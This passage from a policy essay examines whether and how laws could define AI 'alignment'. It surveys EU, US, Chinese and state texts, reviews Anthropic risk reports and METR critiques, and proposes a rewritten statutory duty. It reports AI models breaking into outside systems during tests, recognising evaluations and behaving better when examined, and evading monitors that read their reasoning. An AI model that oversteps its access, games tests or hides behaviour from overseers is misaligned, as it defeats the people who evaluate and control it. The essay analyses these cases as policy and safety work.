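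Anthropic judged this behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued the task recklessly. But in a letter to Congress, the company attributed the incidents to the misconfiguration "rather than evidence of misaligned goals". *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a critic's list of complaints, which includes the letter and says Anthropic later walked it back. Both descriptions could be accurate, since a model with no secret goals can still be reckless. A legislator who asked Anthropic only whether its models were "aligned" could have received either answer.

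### The word in official texts

In November 2023, 28 countries and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain. They warned of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" but did not specify whose intent they meant. The EU's legislators then put the same words into the AI Act.

| Text | Wording | Aligned with whom? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Recital 110 (2024) | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" | Unspecified humans |
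| AI Act, Annex XI (2024) | "model adaptations, including alignment and fine-tuning" | Nobody in particular, because here it is a stage of training |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) | "misalignment with human intent or values" | Unspecified humans, by either of two standards |
| International AI Safety Report (first edition, 2025) | Using capabilities in line with human intentions or values | Developers, users, communities or society, depending on context |
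| US AI Action Plan (2025) | "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship" | A political party |

The AI Act uses "alignment" in two senses and defines neither. In the recital, it means a model's agreement with what people intend. In the annex, it means work that engineers do on a model, which developers of the most powerful models must document. A company could fully document this work and still have a misaligned model. The binding Article 55 doesn't use the word, but it requires those developers to evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain security.

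Companies can show that they comply with these duties by following the voluntary code of practice. The code treats misalignment as one possible source of "loss of control", in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Its list of tendencies that companies should consider when they assess risk has separate entries for misalignment with human intent and with human values. A more useful entry is "lawlessness", which covers acting without reasonable regard for the legal duties a person in the same position would have, or for the legally protected interests of the people affected. The debt collector's agent would fall under this entry without debate over whose values matter.

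The International AI Safety Report, which independent experts write for governments, acknowledges that the meaning of "alignment" depends on context. This fairly describes how researchers use the word, but a court would still have to decide which context applies.

The US plan uses "alignment" in an older, everyday sense, asking officials to test Chinese models for political conformity. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, had described the safety problem without using the word, referring to models that might escape human control or oversight through "deception or obfuscation". Britain has mostly treated alignment as a research problem, and its AI Security Institute launched a fund called the Alignment Project in 2025.

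China is an example of a government choosing the values. Its 2023 measures on generative AI require public services to uphold "core socialist values", and a technical document of February 2024 turned this and other requirements into tests. A provider must draw at least 1,000 questions from a test bank for people to check, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. These thresholds make the duty easy to check, but they don't make the values right, and a government that chooses the values can use that power to censor.

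American states have passed the laws on advanced AI that come closest to regulating alignment, though these laws don't require models to be aligned. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents. An incident occurs, for example, when a model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The law excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it, so developers can test for deception without having to report each instance they provoke.

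New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also regulates published frameworks and incidents. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 counted some cases of a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" as safety incidents. This criterion describes alignment with the user without using the term, and it would not have covered a model that attacked somebody's computers because a user asked it to. Later amendments brought the Act closer to California's law. Illinois's SB 315 has a similar design and adds annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

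The word "alignment" appears mainly in recitals, voluntary codes and reports, while laws that can lead to fines mostly specify conduct and documents. This seems like good drafting, because an inspector can check whether a company published a framework or reported an incident on time, although neither shows that its models are safe.

### Low risk without alignment

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which assesses the risk that its models will cause a catastrophe, breaks the argument about misalignment into eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which they could use without anyone noticing. Others are that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm if it existed. The security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) noted that Anthropic rated the overall risk "low",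 up from "very low" in its previous report.

The evaluation group METR examined the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) offered a best guess that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to the safeguards or the alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

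An example with invented numbers shows why the reason matters. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is severely misaligned. If it is, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it is able to cause a catastrophe, and safeguards would stop half of its attempts. The risk is

0.1 × 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.00005, or 1 in 20,000.

Suppose the next model is no better or worse aligned and has the same safeguards, but the chance that it is able to cause a catastrophe is 1 in 10. The risk is now

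0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.005, or 1 in 200.

The risk has risen a hundredfold with no change in alignment. A regulator who took "low risk" to mean "aligned" would have had no reason to expect this increase.

METR's earlier reviews also relied on temporary reassurance. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) based its conclusion that Claude Opus 4 posed little risk partly on the model's limited capabilities. In a review of Claude Opus 4.6 the following March, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was "very low but not negligible". It said it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

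That was reasonable evidence at the time, though it depended on people noticing incidents. In August, Anthropic discovered that an early version of the same model had been involved in one of the four break-ins, in January 2026. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed the incident. A wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts found no further cases as serious. The break-in happened during a test, so METR's statement about public use remains correct. Still, a report of "no known incidents" is of little use to a regulator unless someone has searched for them.

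### Models that recognise a test

A company can also report excellent test results for a model that behaves worse elsewhere. In September 2026 OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra as the world's "most intelligent and aligned model". The launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, supports the claim with a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. The previous model, without the safeguards used in its products, did so in 48% of cases, and Astra did so in 0%.

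"Aligned" here mostly means understanding what users want and staying within the limits they set. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the technical report on the model's safety, adds that in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. These are useful results about specific conduct. Six days after publication, OpenAI expanded the limitations section to say that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

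Even an ideal test with no failures leaves some doubt about how often a model fails. If a model passes n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is approximately 3/n. After 300 such trials, the model could still fail up to 1% of the time, or 10,000 times in a million tasks.

That calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests and in use. Suppose it oversteps in 5% of real tasks, recognises 90% of tests, and never oversteps in a test it recognises. Examiners would see a failure rate of 0.1 × 5% = 0.5%, a tenth of the real one. They could correct for this if they knew how often the model recognised tests, but they can directly count only the cases in which it writes in its reasoning that it may be in a test. OpenAI acknowledges that it currently measures only reasoning about grading or monitoring that the model puts into words.

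The AI policy publication Transformer quotes Apollo Research, a safety lab that tested Astra, as saying that low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment" when the model so often recognises evaluations.

The problem grew with the next release, described in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which appeared on 17 November. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) relays the card's main findings. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. It scored about the same as its predecessor on most alignment tests. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve. The scores don't establish this, since a model can recognise a test and behave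 no differently. But they can't rule it out either, so they are weak evidence for a legal finding that the model is aligned.

### Four questions for the drafter

The disputes over explanations suggest at least four questions that a sentence such as "providers shall ensure that models are aligned" leaves open.

A definition of alignment should specify whom the system must be aligned with. If it names the operator, the debt collector's agent complies by lying to the mother. If it names humanity, a court has to decide what humanity wants. A drafter can avoid most of these problems by using existing standards for what the operator has authorised and what the law would allow a person in the operator's position to do.

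Alignment could be a property of the model, the product that customers use or the process that trained the model, and a definition should specify which it covers. Claude ran without its usual security safeguards in the tests that led to the break-ins, so those incidents are stronger evidence about the model than about the product. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed that outside evaluators assess "not just completed AI models but training pipelines and processes". There are good reasons to include training. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz discusses events from Anthropic's August report, including a production run that trained directly on misaligned behaviour and training that put grading pressure on a model's written reasoning. Such pressure could teach a model to write reasoning that looks good to the grader, which tests of the finished model might not reveal.

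A definition of alignment should specify what evidence would show it. METR's reviews suggest that a company should have to separate evidence that a model behaves well from evidence that it couldn't do much damage. In its June 2026 progress report, METR (2026) sorted incidents by how deceptive the agent was and how far it knowingly went beyond what the user intended. Those are still judgements, but two people can argue about them using the same transcript.

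A definition of alignment should specify who checks it. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted METR's October review but did neither. For the next month's report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect information that could help competitors. The company's oversight trust could request an external review of the August report but hadn't done so when Mowshowitz wrote about the report.

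Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it isn't, because METR has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and it has no power over Anthropic that Anthropic can't take back. METR disclosed the social ties itself, and its willingness to criticise the August report is evidence that it doesn't just tell Anthropic what it wants to hear. The objection about power is harder to answer. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't choose which of the supervisor's findings to remove.

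### Rewriting the duty

A version that answers the four questions might read:

1. Before releasing a model that can act through software, and after any further training, the provider must measure how often it exceeds its operator's authority, follows an instruction that would be illegal for a person in the operator's position to carry out, misreports its actions, or evades monitoring or shutdown.
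2. The provider must report the results with and without the product's safeguards, keep some tests out of training, and estimate how often the model recognises a test.
3. If the provider argues that the risk is low because of the model's limited abilities, it must say so separately and name the abilities that would defeat the argument.
4. The provider must not release the model if a measured rate exceeds the limit set by the regulator.
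5. An evaluator appointed by the regulator must have access to the model, the training records and the unredacted evidence, and may publish its conclusions without the provider's consent.
6. The provider must report serious violations to the regulator within 15 days of discovering them and notify anyone harmed.

This draft no longer uses the word "aligned". It handles the debt collector's agent easily, at least in the United States, where federal law bars collectors from using deception to get information about a borrower. If the agent usually obeys instructions to deceive, that will be visible in the results. But the employee could instead tell the agent to ring the mother once, without deceiving her, on the morning of her husband's funeral. That may be lawful, and the draft would allow it. People who want AI to act on human values will think this a serious gap. Closing it would mean asking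 a regulator to enforce kindness, and it is probably better to put that requirement in a developer's own specification.

The break-ins show a worse flaw in the draft. They happened during testing, and one involved an early version of a model, but the first paragraph applies only before release. Changing "before releasing a model" to "before giving a model access to outside systems" doesn't fix this, because Anthropic didn't know it had given the models access. The draft needs a separate duty to verify that test systems are isolated, which is unrelated to alignment in any sense. It also needs a duty to search past records, because the 15-day period in the last paragraph begins only when the provider discovers something, so it may never begin if the provider doesn't look.

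A very weak model would pass easily, as it should. The third paragraph would stop the provider from reusing the same argument for a stronger successor without new evidence. For example, if the provider says that the ability to find unknown security flaws would defeat its argument, it would have to make a new case for any new model with that ability.

The draft works least well for a model that hides its behaviour from examiners. Keeping tests out of training makes it harder for the model to learn the answers, but no harder for it to notice that it is being tested. The provider will probably underestimate how often it notices. Access to training records may help, because they could show an evaluator whether training rewarded concealment, and monitoring real use would catch some of what the records miss. No wording can guarantee that the measured rates are accurate. For the most capable models,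 a regulator might have to discount good results if the model often recognises tests, and perhaps limit what it can do without supervision.

Some terms in the draft remain vague, including "authority" and "serious". An operator who tells an agent to "sort out my inbox" has probably authorised it to archive messages but not to delete them all. Regulators can settle cases like these one at a time with examples, as US credit regulators did with "specific reasons". The limits in the fourth paragraph are a bigger problem, because any number chosen now would be partly a guess.

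### Where the comparison with explanations fails

The law requires that an explanation be given to a person. CK's case over her phone contract was slow, but she could bring it because she knew the operator had refused her and she had a right she could assert in court.

Alignment failures often have no such claimant. The mother who gives her daughter's address to a false delivery company may never learn that she spoke to an AI agent. If a model quietly does poor work on safety research, the harm may be spread thinly across everyone, or fall on people years later. And nobody can bring a claim after a large enough catastrophe. Refused borrowers and ride-hailing drivers could test a vague duty to explain, but a vague duty to align models might never be tested in a case. The regulator therefore has to do more of the testing, and needs the right to inspect without waiting for a complaint.

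The organisations whose systems Claude entered are exceptions. They are identifiable victims, and Anthropic says it notified them all. They could sue under ordinary laws on computer intrusion or negligence without having to prove that a model was misaligned.

A credit formula also gives the same score whether or not a court's expert is examining it. Slack and colleagues built models that behaved differently under examination, but they had to design them that way, and a regulator who caught a lender doing the same could blame the lender. An AI model may learn to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it, and its test results may then mislead the developer as much as the regulator. Rules designed to expose a dishonest company don't fully address this, because the company and the regulator may both want to know the truth and still be unable to find out.

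The duty to explain concerns a decision already made, so an investigator can compare the explanation with the records. A finding that a model is aligned is a prediction about how it will behave in new situations, and the records can only make that prediction more or less likely.

### Should lawmakers wait?

There is a serious case for leaving "alignment" undefined for now. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to know whether training only taught the models to do well on those tests. She worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is scientifically premature, because companies don't yet make standard claims that an auditor could show to be true or false.

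A definition adopted today could make this worse. If a statute defined an aligned model as one that passes certain tests, companies would have a strong reason to train models to pass them, and regulators would soon learn less from a pass than they do now. The definition might also specify the wrong thing. In 2016 a legislator could have defined an explanation as a list of the most influential inputs, before researchers had shown how easily a company can change that list. Once companies have spent money complying with a definition, they will also resist replacing it with a better one.

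Most of the useful duties don't depend on a definition of alignment. A company can keep records, report break-ins, admit inspectors and disclose what its safety argument rests on while researchers still disagree about what alignment is. Cotra's own title suggests this, since standards can't develop if outsiders never see the evidence. The case for letting more people examine the data is stronger when the science is weaker.

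Companies and regulators will also keep using the word while legislators wait to define it. OpenAI already markets a model as the world's most aligned, and companies that follow the EU's code have to consider misalignment with "human intent or values". Until a legislator or regulator defines alignment, each company can choose the meaning under which its own model does best.

A legislator could reasonably postpone a general definition and the numerical limits in the draft, and enact the rest. The conduct to measure could be listed in a schedule that the regulator must review every year or two, giving reasons for each change. The regulator would first collect rates of this conduct from several companies on the same tests, including some that no company had seen, and set limits only where the test results matched those in real use. Until then, a company would have to disclose a bad result but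 could still release the model. Anyone who thinks the danger is close will find that too weak. For models that might pose such a danger, a licence or a temporary restriction on what they may do would be more honest than a certificate of alignment, because nobody yet knows how to determine which models should receive one.
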